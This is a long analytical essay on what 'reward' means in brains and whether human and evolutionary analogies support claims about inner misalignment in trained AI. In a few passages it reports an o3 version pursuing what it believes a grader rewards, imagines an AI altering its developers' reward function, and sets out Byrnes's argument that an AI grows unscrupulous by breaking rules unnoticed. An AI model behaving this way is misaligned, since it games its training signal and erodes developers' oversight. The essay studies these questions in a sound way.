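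If reward is any feedback that strengthens behaviour, this signal counts as reward. But it hardly evaluates the behaviour, since it would strengthen a bad habit as readily as a good one. It also offers another explanation of why the woman turns down chocolate for a lollipop. Perhaps she reaches for lollipops because she has done so hundreds of times. Her behaviour would then depart from what her sugar circuit favours, but it wouldn't show that she is pursuing a different goal.

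Other experiments connect dopamine with predictions that have little to do with reward. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, found that dopamine in rats tracked errors in predicting both reward and cues that had no value to the animals. In the three experiments of *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning*, researchers stimulated dopamine neurons while rats were learning. The rats learned to connect the cues before the stimulation with the events that followed, but the cues did not become valuable in themselves. Nasser, Calu and colleagues (2017), in *The Dopamine Prediction Error*, reviewed evidence that dopamine prediction errors contribute to much more than learning what a cue is worth.

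This complicates Turner's distinction between the signals that grade behaviour and the errors the brain uses to learn to predict what it will sense. The distinction may be sound, but it doesn't seem to match the difference between dopamine and other chemicals.

The rival accounts all still rely on reward. Jeong and colleagues assume that some stimuli, such as sugar, are innately meaningful and that others become meaningful by leading to them. In the model of Coddington and colleagues, the error depends on how quickly a mouse collects its water, and that speed matters only because water is good for a thirsty mouse. Learning a task from the action prediction error also requires a system that learns from reward. The dispute is about how the brain uses reward to learn, and every account needs to explain what makes sugar or water rewarding.

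### Liking and wanting

Pleasure, an obvious candidate, is different from desire. Juechems and Summerfield's *Where does value come from?* describes the theory of *incentive salience*, in which the psychologist Kent Berridge separates the two. An animal can "like" sugar because it has stored the fact that sugar tastes good. How much it "wants" sugar also depends on the state of its body, which strengthens or weakens the effect of that stored value. If sugar has a stored value of 5, and the animal's wanting is twice that value when it is hungry and a fifth of it when it is full, then its wanting drops from 10 before a meal to 1 afterwards, while the stored value stays at 5.

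Animals approach food faster or more slowly as soon as their hunger changes, regardless of their earlier training. This is evidence that they don't have to learn the food's new value from experience, because learning it should take longer.

Whether reward is defined as liking or wanting affects whether a person counts as misaligned. Someone who craves a cigarette but doesn't enjoy it is pursuing reward if reward is wanting, and something else if reward is liking. But the wanting definition becomes Collman's in-the-moment reward unless researchers can measure wanting separately from what the person chooses, for example through hunger.

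### The reward paradox

In the maze, the agent receives its reward as a number from outside. Juechems and Summerfield point out that animals receive no such number from nature, and have no special channel for reward alongside sight, hearing and taste. An animal senses the taste of an apple or the warmth of an embrace, and its brain has to work out how good that is. They call this the *reward paradox*. Reinforcement learning explains how rewards shape behaviour, but it assumes a reward function, which in an animal has to come from within.

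One reply is that evolution built the reward function, and Juechems and Summerfield agree that it did for basic needs. The hypothalamus, a small region that monitors the body, signals hunger and fatigue to the dopamine neurons. Some researchers call those neurons a "reward retina", as if they could sense reward directly.

They doubt that the reply covers everything. A hamburger is worth less to someone who is nervous before an exam, and even less to a committed vegetarian. We could treat hunger as part of the agent's surroundings, since the stomach is outside the brain, but it would be odd to treat a moral conviction that way. Yet if the conviction helps determine the reward, then the standard we wanted to use to judge the vegetarian's learning depends partly on what she has learned.

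Those who believe in an innate reward function can reply that the vegetarian's taste buds and stomach would still deliver a reward if she ate the hamburger, and that her conviction changes only the value she expects from eating it. That seems plausible for a hungry vegetarian who remembers enjoying meat, but less so for one who would feel sick after the first bite.

### Reward as progress towards a balance

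Juechems and Summerfield's own solution adapts an old idea. The body has *set points*, such as a normal temperature and enough water, and an animal acts to get closer to them. Reward is then the amount by which an action reduces the distance to them.

Suppose an animal is 3 units short of food and 4 units short of water. If we combine the shortages as we would the sides of a right-angled triangle, which is one version of their formula, its distance from the set point is

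$$d = \sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5.$$

A unit of water reduces the second shortage to 3 and the distance to about 4.24, so its reward is 0.76. The same unit is worth much less to an animal that is equally hungry but less thirsty:

| Shortage of food | Shortage of water | Distance | Reward for a unit of water | Reward for a unit of food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 5 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 1 | 3.16 | 0.16 | 0.93 |
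| 3 | 0 | 3 | −0.16 | 1 |

The very thirsty animal should drink and the others should eat. In the last row, another unit of water takes the animal past its set point, so the reward is negative. A single rule produces all these numbers, but no fixed list of rewards for "water" and "food" could. Researchers may miss this because they usually offer one kind of reward and stop when the animal has had enough.

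This definition removes one of the odd results of Turner's sugar circuit, by whose standard a child should stay hungry and keep tasting sweet things without swallowing. If reward is the reduction in distance, the rewards over a day add up, before any discounting, to

$$(d_0 - d_1) + (d_1 - d_2) + \dots + (d_{T-1} - d_T) = d_0 - d_T.$$

Only the first and last distances remain. An animal that lets its shortage of water grow from 1 to 4 loses about 1.84 and gains the same amount when it drinks enough to return to 1, so it can't benefit from making itself thirsty. The standard also addresses part of Collman's complaint about the sugar circuit, because it is easier to accept as something the animal's behaviour is for.

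Real animals don't always keep to it. They go on eating after experimenters put food directly into their stomachs, and they drink water sweetened with saccharin, which has no nutritional value. Juechems and Summerfield admit that liking alone drives some behaviour, such as taking an extra bite of dessert when full.

They extend the idea from bodily needs to ambitions. A student who has decided to become a lawyer acts to reduce her distance from that goal and doesn't have to calculate the rewards of every possible career. An experiment tested part of this by having people collect lions and elephants for a virtual zoo. They earned money according to whichever animal they had fewer of, so a zoo with 2 lions and 6 elephants earned 2 units. Activity in one part of the prefrontal cortex tracked how far a choice restored the balance, regardless of the total number of animals. Another region tracked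 the imbalance. Because both kinds of animal were ultimately worth money, the experiment can't show that the brain represents truly different goods separately.

The evidence is mixed on whether the brain represents value as a single quantity. Single cells in the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, respond to the value of different drinks regardless of taste, and many researchers take this as a sign that the brain converts everything into a common currency. Juechems and Summerfield instead think that the brain represents separate needs and acts on whichever is most pressing. Both could be true at different stages, since their own formula takes several shortages as input and produces one number.

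### Innate drives as ground truth

Steven Byrnes's account of the brain is close to what Turner had in mind. In *The technical alignment problem*, he divides the brain into a part that learns and a *Steering Subsystem* that doesn't learn its basic rules. The Steering Subsystem contains innate drives, such as avoiding pain and eating when hungry. These drives correspond to the programmer's reward function, and the genome corresponds to the source code. On this view, nothing outside the brain has to supply a reward.

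The account also explains how reward and expectation can differ. The Steering Subsystem usually leaves the learned value function's guess about a plan unchanged, but it can override that guess. For example, a child who thinks a lemon looks delicious starts with a high guess. When she bites into it, the innate circuits replace the guess with a low value, and the learned value function adjusts. Byrnes calls the innate signal "ground truth" because the guesses are predictions of that signal, and the signal doesn't depend on the guesses in the same way.

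If this is right, reward comes from a specific part of the brain, the Steering Subsystem, and is largely independent of the person's choices. The hypothalamus's hunger and fatigue signals are good evidence for this in the simplest drives. The evidence is weaker for social drives. No innate circuit could recognise in advance that a particular friend is proud of you, because the brain has to learn who your friends are and what pride looks like.

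Byrnes answers that the learned guesses also give the Steering Subsystem information about what the person is thinking. Some of them predict innate reactions other than good and bad, and an innate circuit can respond to these predictions without interpreting the thought behind them. A few fixed rules could then produce rewards for friendship or pride, but these rewards would depend partly on what the person has learned. The reward for sugar would therefore be much more independent of learning than the reward for praise.

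### Three answers for people

De Font-Reaulx asks what reward corresponds to in people and first considers *nativism*, the view that reward is the innate signal we get from things like rich food, sex and injury. On this view, everything else, including a 20-dollar bill, gets its value by predicting such signals. This fits temporal-difference learning well. He objects that it makes science and love mere means to more food and sex. He also objects that it implies the best possible life consists of pressing a button that produces the signal, whereas we regard compulsive scrolling on a phone as a problem.

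A nativist can reply, as Turner and Byrnes would, that the signal only trains a person, and that she can want love for its own sake even if innate signals led her to want it. De Font-Reaulx's objection works only against those who think the signal is also the goal. But a nativist who replies this way gives up one of De Font-Reaulx's two requirements for reward, and must still explain what the person is trying to achieve.

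On the goal-based view, which de Font-Reaulx attributes to Juechems and Summerfield among others, reward is progress towards what a person wants for its own sake, such as proving a famous conjecture or seeing her children flourish. But people acquire such goals, presumably by learning. Learning requires a target, and on this view only a goal can provide one, so we would need an earlier goal to explain each new one.

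Juechems and Summerfield recognise this circularity and suggest that it ends with the body's innate set points. In their account, simple needs lead to simple goals, which lead to more complex ones, and other goals come from friends and advertising. They admit that they don't know how people set their goals and suspect that the process is partly arbitrary. Their reply stops the regress, but only by bringing back an innate standard, at least for the first goals.

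In De Font-Reaulx's own proposal, *evidentialism*, different things meet the two requirements. Innate signals are evidence about *basic value*, a quantity that the mind estimates and tries to obtain. He compares this with vision, where light on the retina is evidence of how far away a tree is, but that distance is not a fact about the retina. Likewise, a sweet taste is evidence that food is good, and other evidence can outweigh it. Someone who wants a doughnut may want it less after reading that it contains 600 calories, without having tasted anything.

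This explains why a sensible person refuses the electrode. The stimulation would be misleading evidence, like an optical illusion that we discount once we know how it works. De Font-Reaulx still counts this as reinforcement learning, even though the learner never receives the thing it maximises, because he treats standard reinforcement learning as the special case in which the signal and the target are the same. He also shows that, under standard assumptions, temporal-difference learning can still find the right values if the signals are correct on average. For example, if food with a basic value of 1 gives signals of 0.8 and 1.2 equally often, the estimate settles at 1. But if a lollipop with a basic value of 0.2 always gives a signal of 1, the estimate also settles at 1, which is too high.

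It is harder to say what basic value is. De Font-Reaulx defines it by its role in the mind, as the quantity that motivates people in proportion to how much of it they expect. He denies that this requires him to believe in objective values. He imagines Kurt, who does everything for the sake of holiness. We can explain what Kurt does even if nothing in the world is holy.

That is enough to explain Kurt's behaviour, but not to say whether he has learned the right thing. The three answers give different verdicts on the people in Turner's examples:

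| | She refuses the electrode | She prefers lollipops, though chocolate would activate her sugar circuit more |
|---|---|---|
| Reward is an innate signal | She is not pursuing reward | She is not pursuing the greater reward |
| Reward is progress towards her goals | She is pursuing reward | She is pursuing reward |
| Innate signals are evidence of basic value | She is avoiding misleading evidence | It depends which sweet has more basic value |

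Only nativism gives the verdict that Turner wanted in both cases. It is also the easiest answer for neuroscientists to check, by finding the circuits and measuring their response to chocolate. Under evidentialism, we could learn from the same measurement how strong the evidence for chocolate is, but we would still have to find out what it is evidence of. De Font-Reaulx leaves open whether anything in the world makes such estimates accurate. If nothing does, neither sweet is the right one to prefer, and the woman can't be mistaken about them.

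## Can a vague notion of reward support an analogy from people or from evolution?

Writers on inner alignment discuss people and evolution mainly to learn about AI. They argue by analogy that if some process shaped a mind that came to pursue something other than what the process favoured, training may have the same effect on an AI system. Neuroscientists and philosophers disagree about what a person's reward is. Biologists similarly disagree about fitness, which many people treat as evolution's counterpart to reward. An analogy can still work when its terms are somewhat vague, but how much vagueness is acceptable depends on what we want to conclude from it.

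### What makes an argument by analogy good?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) uses *source* for the case we know about and *target* for the case we want to learn about. Following the philosopher Mary Hesse, it puts the two side by side in a table. Relations across a row are similarities, such as Earth and Mars both orbiting the sun. Relations down a column connect features of the same thing, as when some of Earth's features allow it to support life.

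A long list of similarities doesn't make an analogy strong. For example, someone might argue that simple life may exist on Mars because microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica. Mars is more like Antarctica now than it was 3.5 billion years ago, when it was warmer. But it was probably a better home for life then, because cold makes life harder, so the shared cold weakens the argument.

Hesse therefore required a causal relation in the source between the known similarities and the feature we want to transfer. Paul Bartha's later, less strict account still requires a clear connection between them in the source, but it can be a strong correlation or a mathematical proof instead of a cause. Bartha also requires reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the target, with no critical difference between the two cases.

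The connection behind an analogy can be clear without being precise. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann noticed that a new compound, meperidine, made the tails of mice curve into an S. Only morphine had been known to do this, and the two drugs had similar chemical structures. He guessed correctly that meperidine would also relieve pain, though nobody at the time could have explained how morphine acts on nerve cells.

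Weak conclusions are also easier to support than strong ones. In the eighteenth century Thomas Reid listed what other planets have in common with Earth and concluded that it was "not unreasonable" to think they were inhabited. The philosopher Susan Stebbing found this argument suggestive because its conclusion was so modest, while John Stuart Mill seems to have rejected it because we knew so little about the other planets. Similarly, when people disagree about the evolution analogy, one side is often defending a modest conclusion while the other attacks an ambitious one.

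### Three processes side by side

| | Reinforcement learning in AI | A person's lifetime | Evolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | A network's parameters | Connections in one brain | How common each gene is in a population |
| Outer criterion | Reward from code, tests or a preference model | Innate reward signals, on one account | Fitness, on one account; particular traits, on another |
| When the criterion has an effect | After each attempt or batch of attempts | Many times a day | Over generations |
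| What comes out | A policy, perhaps with learned goals | A person's values | Innate drives and a brain that can learn |
| Who chose the criterion | Developers | Nobody | Nobody |

For the analogy to work, the same relation must hold in each case: several goals satisfy the criterion equally well while the process operates, so the resulting agent may pursue one that departs from the criterion in other situations. For this to hold in people, something must have graded their behaviour, and we must be able to identify it without looking at what they now want.

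Evolution shapes a person's values in two steps. Genes don't contain the values themselves but build a brain with certain drives, and the brain then acquires values by learning. An analogy between AI training and evolution therefore compares a one-step process with a two-step process.

### The drug and the pill

Byrnes's clearest human example of inner misalignment is the person who avoids a highly addictive drug, although their brain's reward function would score taking it as good. *Reward Function Design* adds that some people go further. An alcoholic may take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant, and someone addicted to opioids may take naltrexone, which blocks their effect. Byrnes describes this as people editing their own reward function to agree with their value function. This seems admirable to us because we take the person's side, but a programmer would be worried if an AI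 changed the reward function they had written for it.

The description fits naltrexone better than disulfiram. Disulfiram changes what alcohol does to the body, but not the brain's rule that nausea is bad. But a person who takes either drug is trying to stop a reward from having its usual effect.

Whether this makes the person misaligned depends on what we think the reward system favours. Suppose the drug brings a reward of 10 on the first day and −1 on every day after that, while abstaining brings 0. With a discount rate of $\gamma$ per day, the return from taking the drug is

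$$10 - (\gamma + \gamma^2 + \gamma^3 + \dots) = 10 - \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}.$$

| What the reward system favours | Score for taking the drug | Does someone who refuses depart from it? |
|---|---|---|
| The highest reward today | 10 | Yes |
| The highest return with $\gamma = 0.9$ | 1 | Yes |
| The highest return with $\gamma = 0.95$ | −9 | No |

The verdict changes at a discount rate of about 0.91. An artificial agent's programmer sets this rate. Researchers usually estimate a person's rate from her choices, and a rate estimated that way can't serve as an independent standard for those choices. Taking naltrexone doesn't settle the matter either, because someone who maximised her return at a rate of 0.95 would have good reason to take a pill that kept her from giving in.

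### Pressing the lever

An electrode in the brain seems to be a cleaner test, since it needn't cause years of misery. In 1954 the psychologists James Olds and Peter Milner reported that rats would press a lever to send a weak current into certain parts of their own brains. Some pressed hundreds of times an hour, and in later experiments the rate reached several thousand. In a 1965 experiment by Aryeh Routtenberg and Janice Lindy, rats had an hour a day to press for either food or stimulation, and some chose the stimulation and starved.

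The human evidence comes from a handful of patients. In now-notorious experiments, the psychiatrist Robert Heath let a few patients stimulate their own brains, and one man pressed the button more than a thousand times in a three-hour session. A 1986 case report describes a woman with an electrode for chronic pain who, at worst, used it all day and neglected herself and her family.

None of these rats or patients could have wanted the current before they felt it. Their behavior afterwards suggests that the refusal to wirehead, which Turner took as a sign of misalignment, lasts only until a person has tried the electrode. In a discussion of Pope's views, one reader conceded that someone who had pressed a wireheading button once would want to press it again. But the reader said most people would not press it the first time, and counted that first refusal as the misalignment.

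People can protect their present goals from their reward system by avoiding some experiences. For example, someone who suspects that a drug would change what she wants can decline to try it. An AI system in training often has no such choice, because its developers decide which situations it meets. It has some influence if it explores for itself, since an agent that never goes right never receives the reward on the right, but a developer could still put it there. The analogy from people therefore applies only to AI systems that partly control their own experience.

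Strong stimulation may act on the brain differently from ordinary rewards, so compulsive lever-pressing is a risky measure of what the reward system normally favours.

### A system that nobody meant to maximise

Collman objected that people can't be misaligned with their reward circuitry if the circuitry was never there to be maximised. The analogy still holds, because reward affects what is learned in the same way whatever anyone intended. The CoinRun agent learned to run right because the coins were always at the right-hand end. It would have learned the same thing if its designers hadn't cared about coins and had picked the reward at random. So we can still say that a person's goals differ from what her innate signals strengthened, provided we can identify those signals.

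But Collman's objection does limit what we can infer from the human case. If nobody tried to make people pursue the activation of their reward circuits, then people are not examples of a failed attempt, and even billions of them can't help us estimate how often such attempts fail.

The objection is most damaging to the optimistic use of the human case. Pope hoped that researchers could learn to bring about the kind of inner alignment failure that gave people their values. According to Collman, evolution had already adjusted people's reward signals to the way people respond to them. If so, the results in people are tolerable because of that long adjustment. When a company trains a new system on a new reward function, the reward function has not been adjusted in this way, and this could well be a critical difference between people and the new system.

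### Is fitness more exact than reward?

The analogy from evolution might seem to avoid the vagueness of reward, because biologists can count offspring. *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength* discusses a passage in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent early writer on AI risk, argues that people don't explicitly pursue inclusive genetic fitness, although natural selection optimised for it. He concludes that training "even on a very exact, very simple loss function" doesn't create a mind that pursues the same objective.

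Inclusive fitness counts the effects of an organism's behaviour on its own offspring and on those of its relatives, weighted by the fraction of genes the organism and each offspring are likely to share through descent. For a woman, that fraction is 1/2 for her own child and 1/4 for her sister's child. If she has no children but her help enables her sister to raise three more, she contributes $3 \times 1/4 = 3/4$, compared with 1/2 for having one child herself.

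Inclusive fitness is defined clearly enough, but biologists and philosophers dispute whether selection maximises it. The biologist Alan Grafen has tried to show mathematically that selection tends to produce organisms that behave as if they were maximising their inclusive fitness. Critics, including the philosopher Samir Okasha, have questioned how widely this holds. Trees show how selection can favour the fitter plant at each step and still leave the average plant with fewer offspring. A bush that grows a trunk shades its neighbours and takes their water, so trunks spread. Once every plant has a trunk, they all shade each other and put energy into wood instead of fruit.

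Fitness also has more than one definition. *Concepts of fitness and selection* (2013) discusses four, including one it calls "tautological". It argues that under each definition we can understand fitness as a measure of how intense selection is, which explains why biologists can state the basic theory of evolution without mentioning fitness. Jeler describes a related split among philosophers in *Trait-centered vs. fitness-centered definitions of natural selection*. Some define selection by differences in fitness, and others by a causal relation involving a particular trait.

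Kaj Sotala makes this the basis of an objection to the evolution analogy. He imagines a breeder who likes pale moths. The breeder starts with 120 copies of a gene for pale wings and 80 of a gene for dark wings, and lets the palest moths breed. The next generation has 5,400 copies of the first gene and 2,600 of the second:

$$\frac{5400}{120} = 45, \qquad \frac{2600}{80} = 32.5.$$

The pale gene is fitter by this measure. But the breeder was selecting for pale wings, and the numbers measure how strongly. It would be odd to say that she was selecting for fitness. Sotala thinks the same is true in nature, where soot from factories once favoured dark moths and cleaner air later favoured pale ones. If evolution selected for many different traits at different times, we should expect it to have produced minds that pursue the things selection favoured, such as looking after children, rather than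 fitness itself. Most people do pursue such things.

A critic who posts as leogao replied that dark wings spread whenever they helped moths to survive and reproduce, so reproduction describes what selection favoured better than any list of colours does. Similarly, a program that learns Go will find that different tactics bring reward against different opponents, but we still say that it trains on winning. Another reader of *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength* showed that the two descriptions can coincide. If animals move between cold and warm places, selection favours long fur in the cold and short fur in the heat. We could equally say that it always favours the rule "long fur if cold, otherwise short". With enough such conditions, we could expand fitness into one enormous strategy for every environment the species has met.

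The two descriptions agree about the past. They come apart in environments the species has never met, just as "door" and "red" come apart when the doors turn blue. Fitness is therefore a precise criterion only after we have decided whose genes to count, over what period and in what surroundings, and these decisions affect how well people do by it:

| What evolution favoured, on this reading | How people do by it today |
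|---|---|
| Raising as many children as possible | Badly, since many who could raise six have one or two |
| A large total number of copies of human genes | Extremely well |
| An increase in one's own genes relative to other people's | Average, when we take everyone together |
| Drives such as caring for one's children | Fairly well |

*Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* defends the second row. It counts copies of the genes that define our species and scores humanity more than 10,000 times higher than a typical great ape species. Critics answered that selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, not genes with large totals, and that such a gene can spread even while it drives the population towards extinction. On this reading, which is the third row, humanity as a whole can't succeed or fail, because one person's gain in relative frequency is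 another's loss.

The dispute continued in the comments on *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, where one participant insisted that there was a single most correct measure of success and another called inclusive fitness a confused mixture of two concepts. A November 2024 post, *Evolution's selection target depends on your weighting*, argues that the answer depends on how much weight we give to different individuals. On this evidence, fitness has the advantage over human reward that we can measure it without asking what anyone wants, but it is no more exact as a standard for people in modern conditions.

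### Is birth control an inner or an outer failure?

In *“Inner Alignment Failures” Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures*, John Wentworth argues that contraception, a common example in the evolution analogy, is an outer failure. Evolution optimised for reproduction in the ancestral environment, where wanting birth control pills did no harm because there were none. That criterion doesn't match reproduction today. He says the same failure could happen to a virus, which has no goals. He counts masturbation as a true inner failure because it was possible in the ancestral environment and presumably wasted a little effort, yet evolution never got rid of it.

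He claims that, in general, if the training criterion is a good guide to what we want in deployment, only imperfect optimisation can cause trouble. A system that did badly in deployment would also have scored below the maximum in training, so a perfect search would have rejected it.

Richard Ngo objected that this would make nearly every failure in deployment an outer one, since no training environment contains everything a system will meet. He and Hubinger took the outer criterion to be the objective alone, without the environment. Contraception scores badly on that criterion, so it is a candidate for an inner failure. Wentworth later added a note that the disagreement came largely from definitions, because his critics counted generalisation errors as inner failures. The two sides disagreed about whether the criterion was "fitness" or "fitness in the ancestral environment", not about the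 facts of contraception, and biology alone can't settle which criterion to use.

Sotala questions the facts too. He points out that people could limit their families long before modern contraception, by abandoning or killing infants. During one period of fieldwork among the Ayoreo, foragers in Bolivia, 54 of 141 births ended in infanticide. Foragers generally have smaller families than farmers, for whom children are useful workers. On his account, evolution gave people a way of weighing children against other things, and they still use it. In one 2022 survey, only 22% of people neither had children nor wanted any. Leogao accepts most of this but replies that the same drives now lead to fewer children than they used to, and that this is all the analogy requires.

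### A lifetime or evolution?

Pope and Turner think we should focus mostly on what happens within a person's lifetime. Pope argues that evolution affected our values only through the brain's learning process and reward circuitry, so once we know those and a person's surroundings, evolution adds no information about what that person will value. Our species also evolved only once, whereas billions of people have formed values. He gives about 66% of the weight to evidence from human learning, 4% to evolution and 30% to everything else, including experiments with AI. Turner adds that in almost every way the brain differs from an AI system in training, evolution differs from such a system even more.

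In *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers*, Yudkowsky describes ice cream as containing more sugar, fat and salt than anything our ancestors could have eaten. Taste buds that once guided people to scarce calories now lead them to eat too many. Pope replies that a person who eats ice cream gets a reward and becomes more likely to eat it again, which is how reinforcement learning should work, so nothing has generalised wrongly. The people who hunted gazelles and the people who eat ice cream are different people who learned in different surroundings. The CoinRun agent, by contrast, was a single trained network that the researchers moved to new levels. In Pope's view, developers can avoid the ice cream problem simply by not rewarding bad behaviour.

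One critic answered that developers won't always be able to choose a system's rewards. Once the system goes on learning in the world, they will have fixed only the mechanism that gives out rewards, as evolution did. Another reader compared a language model's long training to evolutionary history, and its use within one conversation to a lifetime. Pope has also faced the objection that people already have their reward circuitry, whereas AI developers have to find a reward function that works, a search more like evolution than like growing up.

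These replies show that each analogy fits some part of AI development, but not that the reason people don't pursue fitness also applies to AI. In *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky argues that evolution gave people motives besides fitness because natural selection can't look ahead and depends on what actually happens, and because brains capable of understanding the links between a trait and reproduction came very late. People have had the concept of natural selection for less than two centuries. Before that, our ancestors could not have pursued fitness because none of them could think of it as a goal.

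A language model is different, because it has read about rewards, graders and its developers' wishes before reinforcement learning begins. If fitness failed to become a goal only because our ancestors had no concept of it, this is a critical difference of the kind Bartha describes. The difference needn't be reassuring, because a system that can think about its training criterion could come to pursue what its developers want, but it could also come to pursue what it believes a grader rewards, as the late version of o3 sometimes did.

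Defenders of the analogy can partly answer with an argument from one reader of Sotala's essay, who said that explicitly pursuing fitness would have served people badly for most of our history even if they had understood it. Working out the consequences takes effort and goes wrong easily, so an innate taste for sugar was safer. If a simple rule of thumb also takes a neural network less computation than reasoning about what its developers want, training may favour the rule even in a network that has a concept of what they want.

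### Which conclusions survive every reading?

A vague term is safe to use in an argument if the conclusion holds on every reasonable reading of that term. So we can test each conclusion people draw from these analogies by checking whether it still holds when we change what we mean by "reward" or "fitness".

| Conclusion | A reading on which it holds | A reading on which it fails |
|---|---|---|
| A drive can persist after its consequences have changed | All of them | None |
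| Learned goals can differ from what was reinforced | Reward is an innate signal | Reward is progress towards one's own goals |
| The difference is large | Evolution favoured raising as many children as possible | Evolution favoured a large total number of human genes |

The conclusion in the first row is what Sotala calls the weak version of the evolution argument, and he accepts it. A liking for sweet things spread when most sweet things were ripe fruit, and people still have it now that most are biscuits. This claim doesn't depend on what we decide evolution was selecting for. Leogao considers the weak version the only argument for inner misalignment that anyone needs.

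It is a little less than inner misalignment, though, which also requires a criterion for the learned goal to depart from. In the second row, the answer depends on how we read "reward". If reward is progress towards a person's own goals, she pursues it by definition. But this reading is a poor basis for an analogy with AI, because in AI the grade exists whether or not the system pursues it. We should compare that grade with whatever graded the person's behaviour. One good case is enough to show that something *can* happen. If innate signals did some of the grading, and the lollipop eater's preference has diverged from them, the conclusion holds even if we know very little about the circuit. Schaumann's argument about meperidine was vague in the same way.

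Claims about how far our values have diverged from fitness need a way to measure the distance. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Yudkowsky's colleague Soares (So8res, 2022) hopes everyone can agree that people regularly trade fitness for other things. His more controversial claim is that if an AI's objectives included goodness only in the way that our values include fitness, the future would not be particularly good. To judge this, we need to know how much fitness our values include. They include a great deal if we count drives such as caring for children, but almost nobody cares about the relative frequency of their own genes.

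Leogao and Sotala had the same difficulty in discussing behaviour. Leogao observed that abstract drives, such as altruism and the fear of death, can suddenly lead to new actions. For nearly all of history nobody could do much about disease, and then people wiped out smallpox. Sotala replied that an ancient listener would have found the technical details baffling but the motive perfectly familiar. How far people have moved therefore depends on whether one compares their actions, which have changed a great deal, or their motives, which have hardly changed.

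Writers who use the same human case also reach opposite conclusions about the direction of the difference. Pope expects values to stay recognisable as a mind becomes more capable, so someone who grew up fond of dogs and then gained enormous power would probably not wipe them out. He also argues that the details of the reward system can't matter very much, because people born blind lack every reward that depends on sight and still develop ordinary human values. If he is right, a rough notion of reward would be good enough for predictions. But one of his readers suggested that sociopaths may have different reward circuitry and very different values as a result. Only some details seem to matter, and it's hard to know in advance whether the errors in a particular AI reward function involve those details.

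Byrnes thinks it matters enormously whether reward depends only on outward behaviour. He asks us to imagine a being that offers a person increasingly bad bargains, ending with the destruction of a planet of happy aliens in return for a bubble tea. Most people would refuse, even though nobody would ever find out. He expects an AI rewarded only for its outward behaviour to become less and less scrupulous in a similar position, because training strengthens the habit each time the AI breaks a rule unnoticed and gains by it.

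Byrnes explains the contrast with the example of a spider. An innate brain circuit can detect a large spider that you can see, but not one that you only know is nearby. If only visible spiders felt bad, you would soon learn to close your eyes. Byrnes believes that the brain avoids this by letting its learned predictions influence the reward, so that the thought of a spider is unpleasant too. The thought of hurting somebody could be unpleasant for the same reason. Most AI reward functions have no such mechanism. Whether the human case is encouraging therefore depends on what determines a person's reward, and a vague notion of reward doesn't specify that.

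The analogies are least useful for estimating how often training goes wrong. Suppose powerful learning processes produce minds that depart from their criterion with some unknown frequency, and we start by treating every value from 0 to 100% as equally likely. If we count evolution as one clear case of departure, there is a 95% probability that the true frequency lies between about 16% and 99%. If we count it as a success, as *Evolution Solved Alignment* does, the range is about 1% to 84%. One case barely narrows the estimate even when everyone agrees on how to classify it, and here the classification depends on the definition of fitness. Human lifetimes are far more numerous, but Pope grants that they cover only a small part of the possible learning processes. People have different childhoods and broadly similar reward circuitry, so from a billion more lifetimes we would learn a good deal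 about the effects of upbringing but very little about the effects of a reward function that no human has had.
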